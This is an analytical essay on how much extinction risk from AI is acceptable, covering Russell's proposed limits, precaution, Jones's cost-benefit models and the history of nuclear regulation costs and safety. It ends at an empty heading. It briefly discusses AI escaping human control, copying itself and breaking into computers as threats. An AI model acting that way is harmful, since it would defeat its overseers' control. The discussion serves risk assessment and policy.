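In testimony for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Russell said people would accept an extinction risk "closer to 1 in 100 million per year", according to PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*. He based this on the background risk from asteroids and similar dangers. In an interview, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), he gave a range from 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion, reasoning that people accept a 1 in 10 million yearly chance of a nuclear meltdown and that extinction would be far worse.

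The asteroid comparison is stronger than the nuclear one. According to Koch's *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, Russell uses an accepted meltdown risk of 1 in a million a year, but the US limit for damage to a reactor core is 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. An AI risk limit based on the US figure would be much looser.

For an individual, a 1 in 100 million yearly risk of everyone dying is a hundredth of the risk that British nuclear regulators regard as broadly acceptable. But with eight billion people alive, it amounts to 80 expected deaths a year. The Dutch rule for nuclear accidents would be far stricter. It cuts the permitted probability a hundredfold for each tenfold increase in deaths, so for eight billion deaths it would allow a yearly risk of about 1 in 60 billion trillion. That is much smaller than the risk from asteroids, so the rule is of no practical use at this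 scale.

Russell said in the interview that AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous. That fits a 10% risk of extinction over a century, or about 0.1% a year. But Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within the next decade at more than 10%, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). That is at least 1% a year, or a million to ten million times Russell's limits.

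The physicist Max Tegmark and three MIT students recommend that companies calculate the "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control, according to News Sniffer's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*. Tegmark does not propose a limit. The constant is named after Arthur Compton, who said he approved the first nuclear test after putting the odds of a runaway fusion reaction at slightly less than 1 in 3 million. Russell's limit of 1 in 100 million a year would allow the same total risk over about 33 years.

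Tegmark's own estimate for AI is 90%, according to PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*. He wants companies to agree on a standard method, partly because a shared result would put political pressure on them. But a loss of control might not cause extinction, so a company would also need to estimate how likely it is to kill everyone before comparing its Compton constant with Russell's limit.

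### What would count as proof?

Russell (2023) told the US Senate in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* that developers should have to show regulators that their systems are safe before releasing them, as makers of reactors, aircraft and medicines do. He acknowledged that "safe" is too vague to prove. Regulators could begin with red lines by requiring proof that a system will not copy itself, break into other computers, reveal classified information or defame real people. A system that crossed a red line would have to come off the market. Staying within the red lines wouldn't show that a system was harmless, but Russell expects the rule to push developers towards systems they can predict and control.

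Companies reply that nobody can give such assurances about current AI. Russell (2024), in *AI: What If We Succeed?*, answers with a story about an aviation industry that breeds giant birds to carry passengers. The regulator won't certify the birds because in tests they eat the passengers or drop them in the ocean. The breeders complain that the safety standard is impossible to meet, but the problem is their decision to use birds. Russell would have developers build AI from parts they understand. He suggests, for example, a system whose only job is to choose the next valid step in a mathematical proof. He also wants chips that run software only if it comes with a proof that it is safe.

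The story is a good answer to the claim that a standard must be unreasonable if an industry can't meet it. But it doesn't show that a safer design could do the same work, and Russell said the alternative he has studied most was still some distance from replacing ChatGPT. Until a safer design can do that work, requiring proof would in practice ban the most capable models. It would also be stricter than the rules in aviation and medicine, where regulators accept tests, engineering analysis and accident records that fall short of mathematical proof.

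A weaker burden of proof might require a safety case that independent experts find convincing. Feakins and colleagues warn that safety cases can turn into "paper safety", documents that merely confirm a decision the company has already made. Putting the burden on the developer therefore achieves little unless someone else judges the evidence and can say no. Voluntary promises to pause are a poor substitute because companies can drop them, and some have.

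### Precaution against everything

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky attacked the demand for proof in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He argued that people discover most dangers, and most remedies, by trying things. A society that allows no trial without a guarantee against error gives up that knowledge, along with wealth that would help it recover from dangers nobody predicted.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that precaution can contradict itself. Almost every choice carries some risk, including the choice to do nothing. Banning a new medicine avoids its side effects but leaves patients with the disease. If precaution forbids any action that might cause serious harm, it forbids both approving the medicine and banning it. People escape the contradiction only by ignoring some of the risks.

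Supporters of precaution can reply that they would apply it only to catastrophes, and Sunstein himself defends a version of this. Wildavsky's argument is weakest for such cases, because extinction leaves nobody to learn or recover. Under this narrower rule, a company could still release medical software by trial and error but would face a much higher standard for a system that might escape human control.

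Under this narrower rule, regulators still have to consider that both allowing and banning AI could lead to catastrophe. AI might help prevent an engineered pandemic, for example, so a long ban could also result in billions of deaths. But a government that delays AI can change its mind later, provided that no disaster happens in the meantime. Precaution therefore supports a temporary delay better than a permanent ban. It also requires some evidence that a catastrophe is plausible, since anyone can invent a story in which a technology ends the world.

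A delay by one country or company might only let a less careful one take the lead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) acknowledges that halting the race would require coordination among all the relevant companies and governments. Without that coordination, a careful developer that stopped would bear all the losses from stopping while removing only part of the risk.

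### How much risk could a better future justify?

Someone who would rather weigh the danger against the benefits can start with a short calculation. Suppose AI brings a one-time probability *d* of extinction. Let V₁ be the value of the future with AI if humanity survives, V₀ the value of the future without AI, and zero the value of extinction. The risk is worth taking if:

**(1 − d) × V₁ > V₀**

The highest acceptable risk is therefore:

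**d = 1 − V₀/V₁**

The cutoff is 50% if AI would make the future twice as valuable, and about 4.8% if it would make the future 5% more valuable. A one-time limit of 1 in 100 million would follow only if AI improved the future by about one part in 100 million. Nobody who expects large benefits from AI could get Russell's limit from this formula, so the limit has to be justified by consent, caution or the possibility of waiting.

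The Stanford economist Charles Jones tries to estimate V₀ and V₁ in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a 2023 working paper published as a journal article in 2024. He assumes that a year of life is worth about $250,000 to an average American, or six times that person's yearly consumption. The results depend heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which is measured by a number called γ (gamma). If γ is 1, doubling people's consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing however rich they already are. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before.

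In Jones's simpler model, AI raises consumption by 10% for each year of use but also adds a 1% chance of extinction each year. With γ at 1, the best choice is to use AI for 40 years, by which time consumption has risen 55-fold and the total risk of extinction is about one in three. With γ at 2, the best choice is to stop after four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57% and the total risk is 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, the best choice at either value of γ is not to use AI at all. Jones chose both yearly risk figures for illustration.

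His second model has a single, immediate risk of extinction, so the formula for *d* applies directly. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. AI either raises growth to 10% or makes consumption infinite at once. It may also halve the death rate, raising life expectancy to 200 years. The table shows the highest risk worth taking in each case.

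| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

The middle row is easy to check. With γ at 2, yearly wellbeing is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption and today's average is 1. Wellbeing is now 6, and no amount of wealth can raise it above 7. Each future year counts for 2% less than the one before, because Jones combines a 1% discount with the 1% death rate. Adding up all future years gives:

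- **Without AI:** 7/0.02 − 1/0.04 = 325
- **With 10% growth:** 7/0.02 − 1/0.12 ≈ 342
- **With 10% growth and longer lives:** 7/0.015 − 1/0.115 ≈ 458

The cutoff is about 5% (1 − 325/342) for growth alone and about 29% (1 − 325/458) if people also live longer. Extra wealth soon stops adding much to well-being, but an extra year of life stays valuable, and extinction also takes away years of life.

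Growiec and Prettner reach a similar conclusion about wealth. In their model, a planner acting for humanity would pay a great deal to reduce the risk of extinction, and might give up transformative AI altogether if the risk couldn't fall to zero. The gains from growth outweigh the risk only if wellbeing can rise without limit.

### What the cutoffs leave out

Much of the high cutoff for longer lives comes from assuming that people would never get them without AI. If ordinary medical research would halve the death rate 50 years from now anyway, the cutoff falls from 29% to about 20%, with γ at 2 and 10% growth.

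Caring more about future generations can raise or lower the cutoff. Jones reduces the discount rate so that later years count for almost as much as earlier ones. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, the cutoff falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't extend life, because a longer future is at stake. But if AI does extend life, the cutoff rises from 30% to 91%. In his model, fewer people die while the birth rate stays the same, so the population also grows much larger. Someone who puts little value on adding people to the world would accept much less risk.

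The 91% figure also depends on the assumption that people can't live longer without AI. If medicine would halve the death rate after 50 years without AI, the figure falls to about 22%. A result that changes so much with one assumption is a poor basis for a policy that could end in extinction.

The formula also compares using AI now with never using it, but Jones notes that it may be better to wait until the risk is lower. Suppose the risk today is 10%, and AI would bring 10% growth and longer lives. With γ at 2, that risk is well below the 29% cutoff. But under the same assumptions, waiting ten years would be better if the delay reduced the risk to 5% or less. So even if a developer showed that its system was worth the risk, releasing it now could still be a mistake.

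People would also disagree about the right cutoff because they have different amounts to lose. In the simpler model with γ at 2, someone who consumes twice as much as the average American wouldn't accept even the 1% yearly risk, while someone who consumes half as much would accept a 2% yearly risk, at least for a while. This complicates the argument from consent, because many of the people who haven't been asked are poor, and some of them might want AI sooner than rich people do.

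Jones treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. He acknowledges that many people would consider extinction worse. If they are right, his cutoffs are too high.

### How much to spend on reducing the risk

Even a small reduction in the risk of extinction from AI would be worth a great deal. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, points out that cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million lives in expectation. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, considers what people would pay to reduce the risk purely out of self-interest. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than a year of American GDP per head. For comparison,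 he notes that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to Covid-19, whose mortality risk was about 0.3%.

Jones's main example, in a March 2025 draft, assumes a 1% risk of extinction that arrives after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Under these assumptions, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP every year, which reduces the risk to 0.67%. Giving some weight to one future generation the size of today's population raises the best level to 29.5%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best level averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs, mostly because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it.

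Spending 15.8% of GDP a year is hard to reconcile with Jones's own value of life. At $85,000 of GDP per person, it would cost each person about $134,000 over ten years. Cutting the risk from 1% to 0.67% is worth only about $33,000 to someone who values their life at $10 million. The model seems to include the benefits of ten years of spending but only one year of lost consumption, and the simulations would have the same problem. If the model included the full cost and kept Jones's other assumptions, no spending would be worthwhile at a 1% risk. At a 5% risk, the best level of spending would be roughly 8% of GDP a year.

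The basic argument holds without the model. If a programme could remove a 1% risk entirely, it would be worth spending up to about 12% of GDP a year on it for ten years. But nobody knows what such a programme would consist of or how much risk it would remove. The case for spending this much depends more on those two unknowns than on the value of a life.

### When the loss is infinite

Some people think extinction is infinitely bad, because it would cut off an unlimited number of future lives. No safeguard could then fail a test like ALARP by costing too much. But a cost-benefit rule would also treat small and large risks the same, because a one-in-a-billion chance of an infinite loss and a 90% chance of it both have an infinite expected loss. If refusing AI also carries some chance of extinction, the rule would forbid that choice too, which is a mathematical version of Sunstein's objection.

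An infinite benefit causes the opposite problem. With γ at 1 or below, infinite consumption gives infinite wellbeing, and the highest acceptable risk in Jones's model is 100%, so any risk short of certain extinction would be acceptable. He finds this unappealing, and it is one reason he prefers higher values of γ, which keep yearly wellbeing finite. If both futures are infinitely valuable, V₀/V₁ is undefined and the formula gives no answer.

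Keeping each year's wellbeing finite isn't always enough, because the total over an endless future can still be infinite. In Jones's model with infinite consumption and no gain in life expectancy, the acceptable risk approaches zero as the discount rate does. At that limit, no one-time risk would be worth taking, because even unlimited wealth would add little to the value of an endless future.

A regulator could instead compare probabilities first and always choose the option with the lowest chance of extinction. This rule would distinguish a one-in-a-billion risk from a 90% one. But it would also rule out a cure for cancer that added a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction, so benefits would almost never affect the decision.

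A fixed cap such as Russell's avoids this. The developer may not proceed if the risk of extinction is above the cap. Otherwise, the regulator compares costs and benefits as usual and ignores the remaining risk. The claim that extinction is infinitely bad can't justify the cap, because it would require a cap of zero. The cap needs another basis, such as the asteroid risk people already live with.

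## Did safety regulation make nuclear power expensive?

Opponents of strict AI limits often cite nuclear power as a technology that safety rules priced out of the market. The example supports them only if the cost of building reactors rose, safety rules caused much of the rise, and the rules improved safety too little to justify the expense. American costs clearly rose a great deal. It is much less clear how much of the rise the rules caused, and there is very little evidence about how much they improved safety.

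Most researchers compare "overnight" costs, meaning what a plant would cost if its builders could finish it in one night and pay no interest. This makes plants from different periods easier to compare, but it leaves out much of the cost of delay.

### How much costs rose

Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, collected the overnight costs of 349 reactors in seven countries. The table shows figures from their data for three of these countries, as given by Pielke (2026) in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*. Costs are in 2010 dollars per kilowatt of capacity and exclude Japan's first demonstration reactors.

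| Country | Earlier reactors | Later reactors |
|---|---|---|
| United States | about 1,000 (1960s) | up to nearly 11,000 (finished after 1979) |
| Japan | 1,300 to 2,400 (begun by the late 1970s) | 2,200 to 5,700 (begun from the 1980s to 2004) |
| South Korea | about 3,500 (begun in 1972) | 1,690 (begun in 1997), then 1,762 to 2,061 (begun from 2008 to 2013) |

Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus concluded that rising costs are not inherent in the technology. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, thought the same data supported the opposite conclusion. Costs seemed to fall in the modern era in only one of the seven countries, South Korea, and its figures came from the national nuclear utility without an independent audit. They also objected that the original study left out interest and counted small American demonstration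 reactors from the 1950s and early 1960s. Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip (2017), in *Apples and oranges*, replied that their critics had confused a rise in costs from one plant to the next with overruns on a single plant.

Both sides accept that American costs rose steeply and that the trend in each country depends on its institutions. The objection about interest may help those who blame regulation, because if rules delayed construction, overnight costs, which exclude interest, understate what the rules cost.

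France had stable rules, a single state utility and only a few reactor designs, so changing regulations should have done less damage there. Grubler (2009), in *An Assessment of the Costs of the French Nuclear PWR Program 1970-2000*, found that the cost per kilowatt still rose about 3.5 times after inflation between the first reactors and the last four. He had no costs for individual reactors, so he inferred them from yearly spending and construction dates, using 24 sets of assumptions. Average construction time doubled, from 63 months to 126. He mainly blames the move to larger reactors and the decision to replace a proven American design with a French one. He thinks safety improvements played only a small part, but he doesn't measure their effect.

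In *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power*, Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2015) used figures from France's national auditor and found that earlier studies had exaggerated the rise in French construction costs. They also found signs that builders learned from repeating a reactor of the same size and type. Koomey and colleagues say the auditor left out €10 billion of construction costs. Including it would raise the total by about 14%, but wouldn't change the trend much unless most of the money was spent on the later reactors. Even on the lower estimates, French costs seem to have at least doubled, so costs can rise a long way without constant changes in the rules.

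### The regulatory ratchet in the cost records

In *Costs of Nuclear Power Plants*, the physicist Bernard Cohen (1990) made the classic case against the regulators. Large American plants finished in the early 1970s typically cost $170 million, while those finished in 1983 averaged $1.7 billion. Consumer prices rose by a factor of only 2.2 over roughly the same period. He cites a study that found new requirements in the 1970s raised the steel needed for a plant by 41%, the concrete by 27%, the piping by 50% and the electrical cable by 36%.

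Cohen estimates that the cost of labour and materials for a nuclear plant doubled between 1971 and 1980, after adjusting for inflation. Over the same years, the time needed to complete a plant rose from 7 years to 12, which he says doubled the final cost again. He concludes that regulation quadrupled the cost of a plant, "quite aside from the effects of inflation".

But Cohen's second doubling depends heavily on inflation and interest rates. Inflation was 4% a year in 1973 and 12% in 1980, and he uses 15% as an example interest rate. With inflation at 4%, interest at 7%, and the average dollar spent halfway through the project, stretching construction from 7 years to 12 would have raised the final cost by about 30%. Together with his first doubling, that would have multiplied the cost by about 2.6 instead of four. Delay and high interest rates each made the other more expensive, so there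 is no single correct way to divide the cost between them.

Cohen also reports yearly estimates by an engineering firm of what a standard plant would cost without interest. The firm made separate estimates for the typical nuclear project and for a small group of the cheapest ones. General inflation averaged 5.7% a year, which gives these results for 1976 to 1988:

| Type of plant | Average yearly rise in cost | Total rise after inflation |
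|---|---|---|
| Typical nuclear plant | 13.6% | 138% |
| Cheapest nuclear plants | 8.4% | 35% |
| Coal plant | 7.7% | 25% |

The cheapest nuclear plants had the same regulator as the others and paid about the same for materials, yet their costs rose only slightly faster than those of coal plants. The difference was in labour, on which the typical plant was spending 2.3 times as much as the cheapest plants by 1987, and nearly five times as much on site supervision.

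Cohen's explanation is that regulators kept changing the rules while plants were under construction, and that some projects suffered more than others. Builders sometimes had to chip out finished concrete. If two pipes got in each other's way, a supervisor could no longer move one a few inches. Engineers at head office had to recalculate the pipe's resistance to vibration and earthquakes while the pipefitters waited. Pielke cites a count showing that the number of regulators' guides on design and construction grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. In *Dismal Science Meets Nuclear Power*, Komanoff, a critic of the industry's cost forecasts, likewise attributes most of a sixfold rise in real costs to greater complexity, wider scope and closer regulatory surveillance.

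### How much of the rise did regulation cause?

In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (2020), Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues studied 107 American plants and found that costs more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. Repeating a standard design didn't prevent this. For three of the four most common designs, the first plant was the cheapest.

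They then examined one design in detail and found that indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, made up 72% of its cost increase between 1976 and 1987. Regulation caused part of this. The engineers who compiled the original data blamed the growing number of safety rules, along with rework, designs that weren't ready in time and low morale. But the accounts don't separate regulatory costs from the others, because an engineer's salary is recorded the same way whether the engineer is writing a report for the regulator or correcting a colleague's drawing.

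To separate the causes, Eash-Gates and colleagues looked more closely at the containment building, the steel and concrete shell around the reactor. They attribute about 30% of the increase in its cost between 1976 and 2017 to safety staff and procedures slowing work on site, and about another 30% to research and design changes. Most of the rest came from workers getting less done for other reasons. Interviews with labourers suggested that they were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mainly because tools or materials were missing, work areas were overcrowded or crews' schedules clashed.

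The 30% figure may not hold for whole plants, because the direct costs that Eash-Gates and colleagues studied were only 3% to 4% of a plant's total. Some design changes also had a safety purpose. For example, Westinghouse's newer reactor has a steel shell five times as thick as the old one, partly so that air can cool it in an emergency without help from operators. Eash-Gates and colleagues count this change as research and design, but a critic of regulation might count it as a cost of safety.

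Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns*, modelled the cost gap between a well-run American plant and a typical one in 1987. The typical plant cost $1.31 billion more, including interest. They attribute 41% of this difference to designers and managers, 26% to construction subcontractors, 22% to the regulator and 11% to equipment suppliers. The results depend on rather strong assumptions, such as that the regulator caused all the rework that resulted from incomplete designs. When the researchers rated the subcontractors as average instead of fairly good, the subcontractors' share rose from 26% to 38%.

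Their 22% also leaves out costs that both plants had to pay, such as the extra steel and concrete. Combining their result with Cohen's figures gives a rough estimate of regulation's total share. The typical plant's cost rose by 138% after inflation, and 35 percentage points of that increase also occurred at the cheapest plants. If regulation caused all of those 35 points and 22% of the remaining 103, it caused about 42% of the whole increase. If nuclear costs would have risen by 25% anyway, as coal plants' costs did, the share falls to about 24%.

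This calculation is crude, and it starts in 1976, after regulators had already added many requirements. But it suggests that regulation caused a large part of the rise, though not most of it. Someone who also blames the regulator for most of the bad management, as Cohen seems to, would put regulation's share much higher.

### What changed after Three Mile Island

Nordhaus puts more of the blame on regulation in *It's the Regulation, Stupid*, a 2024 Breakthrough Institute article. He argues that American costs rose in two steps, each after a major revision of the rules. The first followed the 1971 Calvert Cliffs court decision, which made the Atomic Energy Commission carry out its own environmental reviews. Reactors finished under the new rules took over two years longer and cost about 25% more. The second followed the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Reactors then under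 construction had a median cost 2.8 times that of earlier ones and took 2.2 times as long to finish.

The timing supports Nordhaus, but comparing plants that opened before the accident with those that opened after it probably exaggerates the accident's effect. A reactor begun in 1972 would have opened before the accident if construction went smoothly, but would still have been unfinished in 1979 if it went badly. The later group therefore contains more than its share of projects that were already in trouble.

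Some builders also coped well with the new rules. The St. Lucie 2 reactor in Florida took six years to build and cost $3,100 per kilowatt, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*. Cohen himself thought that the safety lessons of Three Mile Island added only a few percent to costs. The total increase could still have been much larger if the expensive part was changing half-built plants.

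Demand had also weakened before the accident. Koomey and colleagues point out that 40% of American nuclear cancellations came before it. Falling demand can raise the cost of the remaining plants, because builders lose the chance to repeat their work. Grubler reports that the French industry stretched out construction after 1981 partly to keep skilled workers employed when orders fell.

America's most recent large reactors, Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia, cost about $35 billion, partly because those skills had disappeared. Pielke cites a US Energy Department report that blames failed component tests, late deliveries, unfinished engineering and a workforce with little experience after a 30-year break in construction. The second reactor cost less than the first. Strict rules probably helped cause the break, as critics of regulation can argue, but high interest rates and lower forecasts of electricity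 demand also discouraged orders.

### What South Korea and China show

If South Korea's figures are right, a country can build modern reactors for decades without costs rising. That doesn't show that regulation is cheap, because South Korea also had steady orders, a standard design and one company that designed, built and ran the plants, and it is hard to tell which of these mattered most. The standard design may have mattered less than people think. Nordhaus notes that the country first built nine imported reactors of three designs, at costs comparable to much of the later standard fleet.

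Nuclear costs in South Korea fell for 25 years, so any regulatory ratchet there must have added less to costs than experience saved. This is hard to reconcile with Devanney's claim that regulators absorb every saving, unless politicians held the regulator back for the whole period. Devanney does point to South Korean politicians' control over the regulator.

The most recent South Korean reactors in the data took 72 to 79 months to build, up from 50 to 58 for those just before them. Pielke attributes the increase partly to a 2012 scandal over the certification of parts. A regulator that interferes little with construction can save money, but correcting a failure of quality control later is also expensive.

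Construction costs in China had halved by the early 2000s and have stayed fairly level since, according to *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025). The paper mainly credits parts made in China, some of which cost half as much as imports, along with stable rules and cheap loans. Costs stayed level even though China sped up its adoption of advanced safety features after the Fukushima accident in 2011. As with South Korea, independent checks on the figures are scarce, but China's experience suggests that frequent rule changes during construction may raise costs more than strict rules do.

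### The cost of getting a licence

Licensing can be expensive even if the regulator asks for no changes to the plant. But the regulator's fees hardly matter for a large reactor, and Forsyth and colleagues treat them as negligible. The NRC has recently charged about $300 an hour for reviews, so 200,000 hours of work would cost about $60 million, or less than 0.2% of the cost of the two Vogtle reactors.

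A small company with a new design is in a harder position. NuScale, the first company to obtain American certification for a small modular reactor, says it spent more than $500 million and two million hours of labour preparing its application. The NRC accepted the application in March 2017 and its staff finished the technical review in August 2020, but it did not formally certify the design until January 2023. Meanwhile, NuScale had decided to enlarge the reactor, which required a further approval.

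The certified design had 12 reactors of 50 megawatts each. If NuScale sold only one such plant, the $500 million would add about $830 per kilowatt to its cost, nearly half the overnight cost of a recent South Korean reactor. Spread over 20 plants, it would add only $42 per kilowatt. Certification is therefore a much bigger obstacle for a company without customers yet than for one that expects to build a large fleet. Some of the $500 million, however, paid for engineering that NuScale would have needed anyway.

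Reviews of conventional reactors grew much longer in the 1970s. *Splitting the Uranium Triangle* (Benson 2022) found that construction permits took an average of 14 months if regulators issued them before the 1971 court decision, and 33 months if companies applied after it. Operating permits took 21 months before the decision and 46 months for plants under review when it came. Reviews had started getting longer in the late 1960s, so the decision can't explain the whole increase.

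Public hearings were one source of delay, though researchers disagree about how much blame protesters deserve. Bernard Cohen describes opponents of the Shoreham plant in New York reading newspaper articles aloud for days, and says they held up its construction permit for three years. Linda Cohen (1979), in *Essays on the Economics of Licensing Nuclear Power Plants*, studied plants licensed between 1967 and 1978. As Benson summarises her results, the authorities rejected or set aside 89 of 103 substantive objections. Hearings that dealt with accident risk still took about 11 months longer. She concluded that most delay came from the regulator's uncertainty about whether reactors were safe, and that procedural tricks seldom worked.

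If she is right, shortening the hearings would save less time than resolving the technical questions sooner, which could require a larger regulator. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (2026), the Energy Innovation Reform Project's proposals for speeding up the NRC, recommends ending mandatory hearings but also hiring enough staff for the agency's key offices.

### Did the rules make reactors safer?

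Cohen reports that many people who designed and built reactors privately thought the new rules had not made them any safer. Each rule fixed a particular weakness, but the extra pipes and wires also created more places where something could break. He thought it was hard to tell which effect was larger.

Benson compared how long each reactor had waited for its operating licence with the number of minor safety incidents it later reported. After adjusting for the reactor's age, its technical features and other conditions, he found that a 1% longer review was associated with 0.4% fewer incidents a month. On that estimate, a reactor whose review took twice as long would report about 24% fewer incidents. Benson doesn't claim that the longer reviews caused the difference. A cautious utility might have taken longer over its application and also run its plant more carefully.

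Minor incidents are also a poor guide to the accidents that matter most. Nordhaus points out that Three Mile Island, which happened before most of the new rules existed, exposed about two million people to an average of only 2 millirem. Under the linear model, that total dose of 4,000 person-rem would cause about two cancer deaths, and avoiding it would be worth $29 million at the NRC's current value of $7,300 per person-rem. Rules that added hundreds of millions of dollars to the cost of each plant can't be worthwhile if they only prevent accidents like that one.

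The rules might still be worthwhile if they prevent much worse accidents. Suppose they add $1 billion to the cost of a reactor that runs for 40 years, and that a severe accident would do $200 billion of damage. The rules then break even if they reduce the chance of such an accident by 1 in 200 over the reactor's life, or about 1 in 8,000 a year. Severe accidents are very rare, and counting minor incidents can't show whether the older plants were dangerous enough for a reduction that large to be possible.

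### Which of these costs could AI developers face?

Changing the rules halfway through a project could be expensive in AI too. If a regulator required a developer to remove dangerous material from a model's training data after training had finished, the developer might have to retrain the model. Retraining is the closest equivalent to chipping out concrete. Unless the danger was urgent, a regulator could apply such a rule only to models whose training hadn't started, which would avoid most of the cost.

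Delay is likely to do less damage in AI than in nuclear power. A reactor waiting for a licence earns nothing while interest builds up on billions of dollars, and its owner can't use it for anything else. An AI developer waiting to release a model can use the same chips to serve existing customers or train the next model. It still loses sales, and perhaps its lead over rivals, but much less of its capital sits idle.

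Published estimates of what AI rules cost are modest, although they mostly concern ordinary products. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that a typical "high-risk" system worth €170,000 would cost €6,000 to €7,000 to bring into compliance and another €3,000 to €7,500 to verify. Together, that is 5% to 9% of the system's value. The estimate covers products such as software for screening job applicants, not frontier models.

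Developing a frontier model costs far more than complying with safety rules, and much of the compliance work doesn't grow with the size of the model. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. If a developer employed 25 people at $400,000 a year each to test its models and write the documents that regulators require, it would spend $10 million a year, or 1% of the cost of a $1 billion training run. Even if compliance cost five times as much, AI rules would add much less to costs than nuclear rules seem to have added.

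The same $10 million could be prohibitive for a small company. A training run that just reaches the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations might cost only about $14 million, assuming chips rent for $2 an hour and each performs 400 trillion useful operations a second. A company with one such model would probably spend less than $10 million on compliance, but it would still need people who could test for dangerous capabilities. The $500 million revenue cutoff in California's and New York's laws avoids this problem, because $10 million is less than 2% of any covered developer's revenue. But a smaller company could release an equally dangerous model without having to publish a framework.

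## Do strict standards cost lives by keeping out safer alternatives?

A strict safety rule can cause deaths if it keeps out a fairly safe technology and people go on using a more dangerous one. Critics of nuclear regulation think this has happened on a large scale, because countries that built fewer reactors burned more coal. Whether they are right depends on how many people each energy source kills and what people used instead of nuclear power.

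### Deaths per unit of electricity

Coal kills more people than solar power partly because it generates much more electricity, so a fair comparison divides the deaths by the electricity produced. The usual unit is the terawatt-hour (TWh), roughly what 150,000 people in the European Union use in a year. Our World in Data's *What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?* gives these figures:

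| Source | Deaths per TWh |
|---|---|
| Coal | 24.6 |
| Oil | about 18 |
| Gas | about 3 |
| Hydropower | 1.3 |
| Wind | 0.04 |
| Nuclear | 0.03 |
| Solar | 0.02 |

*Electricity generation and health* (Markandya and Wilkinson, 2007) estimated the figures for coal, oil and gas from European data. Our World in Data attributes 88% to 99% of the deaths to long-term effects. Nobody can identify most of the victims, so researchers have to estimate how much pollution a plant releases, how many people breathe it, and how much it raises their risk of dying. The figures also include accidents in mining, transport and construction.

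The fossil fuel figures are probably too low for the world. European plants have strict pollution controls, plants in countries such as China tend to be closer to cities, and newer research finds that air pollution is more harmful than researchers thought in 2007. At the 2007 European rates, fossil-fuel electricity would have killed about 280,000 people worldwide in 2021. Our World in Data calculates from newer research that the number is between 1.1 million and 2.55 million a year, which would put coal at 93 to 224 deaths per TWh. But its *Death rates from energy production per TWh* (2026) still uses the 2007 rates.

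The nuclear figure comes from two accidents. Our World in Data attributes 433 deaths to Chernobyl and 2,314 to Fukushima, where nearly all resulted from the evacuation, and divides the total by the 96,876 TWh that reactors produced from 1965 to 2021. The total leaves out most of the cancers that the linear no-threshold model predicts from small doses spread across Europe. Cardis and colleagues, at the International Agency for Research on Cancer, projected in 2006 that Chernobyl would cause about 16,000 cancer deaths by 2065. With their figure, the nuclear rate rises to about 0.19 deaths per TWh, which is several times the rate for wind but less than a tenth of the rate for gas.

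A much worse nuclear accident is possible, and a single disaster can greatly raise an energy source's death rate. The failure of China's Banqiao Dam in 1975 killed about 171,000 people, and without it hydropower's death rate would be 0.04. If a nuclear accident had killed as many people, nuclear power's rate would be about 1.8, still below that of gas. Nuclear accidents would have had to kill roughly 290,000 people to match the rate for gas, and 2.4 million to match the rate for coal.

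Nuclear power has been much safer than coal under any reasonable method of counting deaths from low radiation doses. Its ranking against wind and solar is much less certain, because the wind and solar figures come from a database that ends in 2013 and relies on reports in English or English translation. The database even includes the rupture of a water tank during a test at a solar factory.

The higher Chernobyl estimate and the coal figure both add up small risks across millions of people, so anyone who rejects the first for that reason has the same reason to doubt the second. The coal figure has firmer support, though, because researchers can study people who breathe ordinary levels of pollution.

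A one-gigawatt reactor that runs 90% of the time produces about 7.9 TWh a year. At the rates in the table, producing the same electricity would kill about 190 people a year with coal, about 24 with gas, and almost nobody with wind or solar. Keeping out a reactor therefore caused far more deaths when the alternative was coal than it would now if wind and solar could supply the electricity instead. Safety rules also seem to have caused only part of the rise in nuclear costs, so they don't explain every reactor that nobody built.

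### What happened when reactors closed

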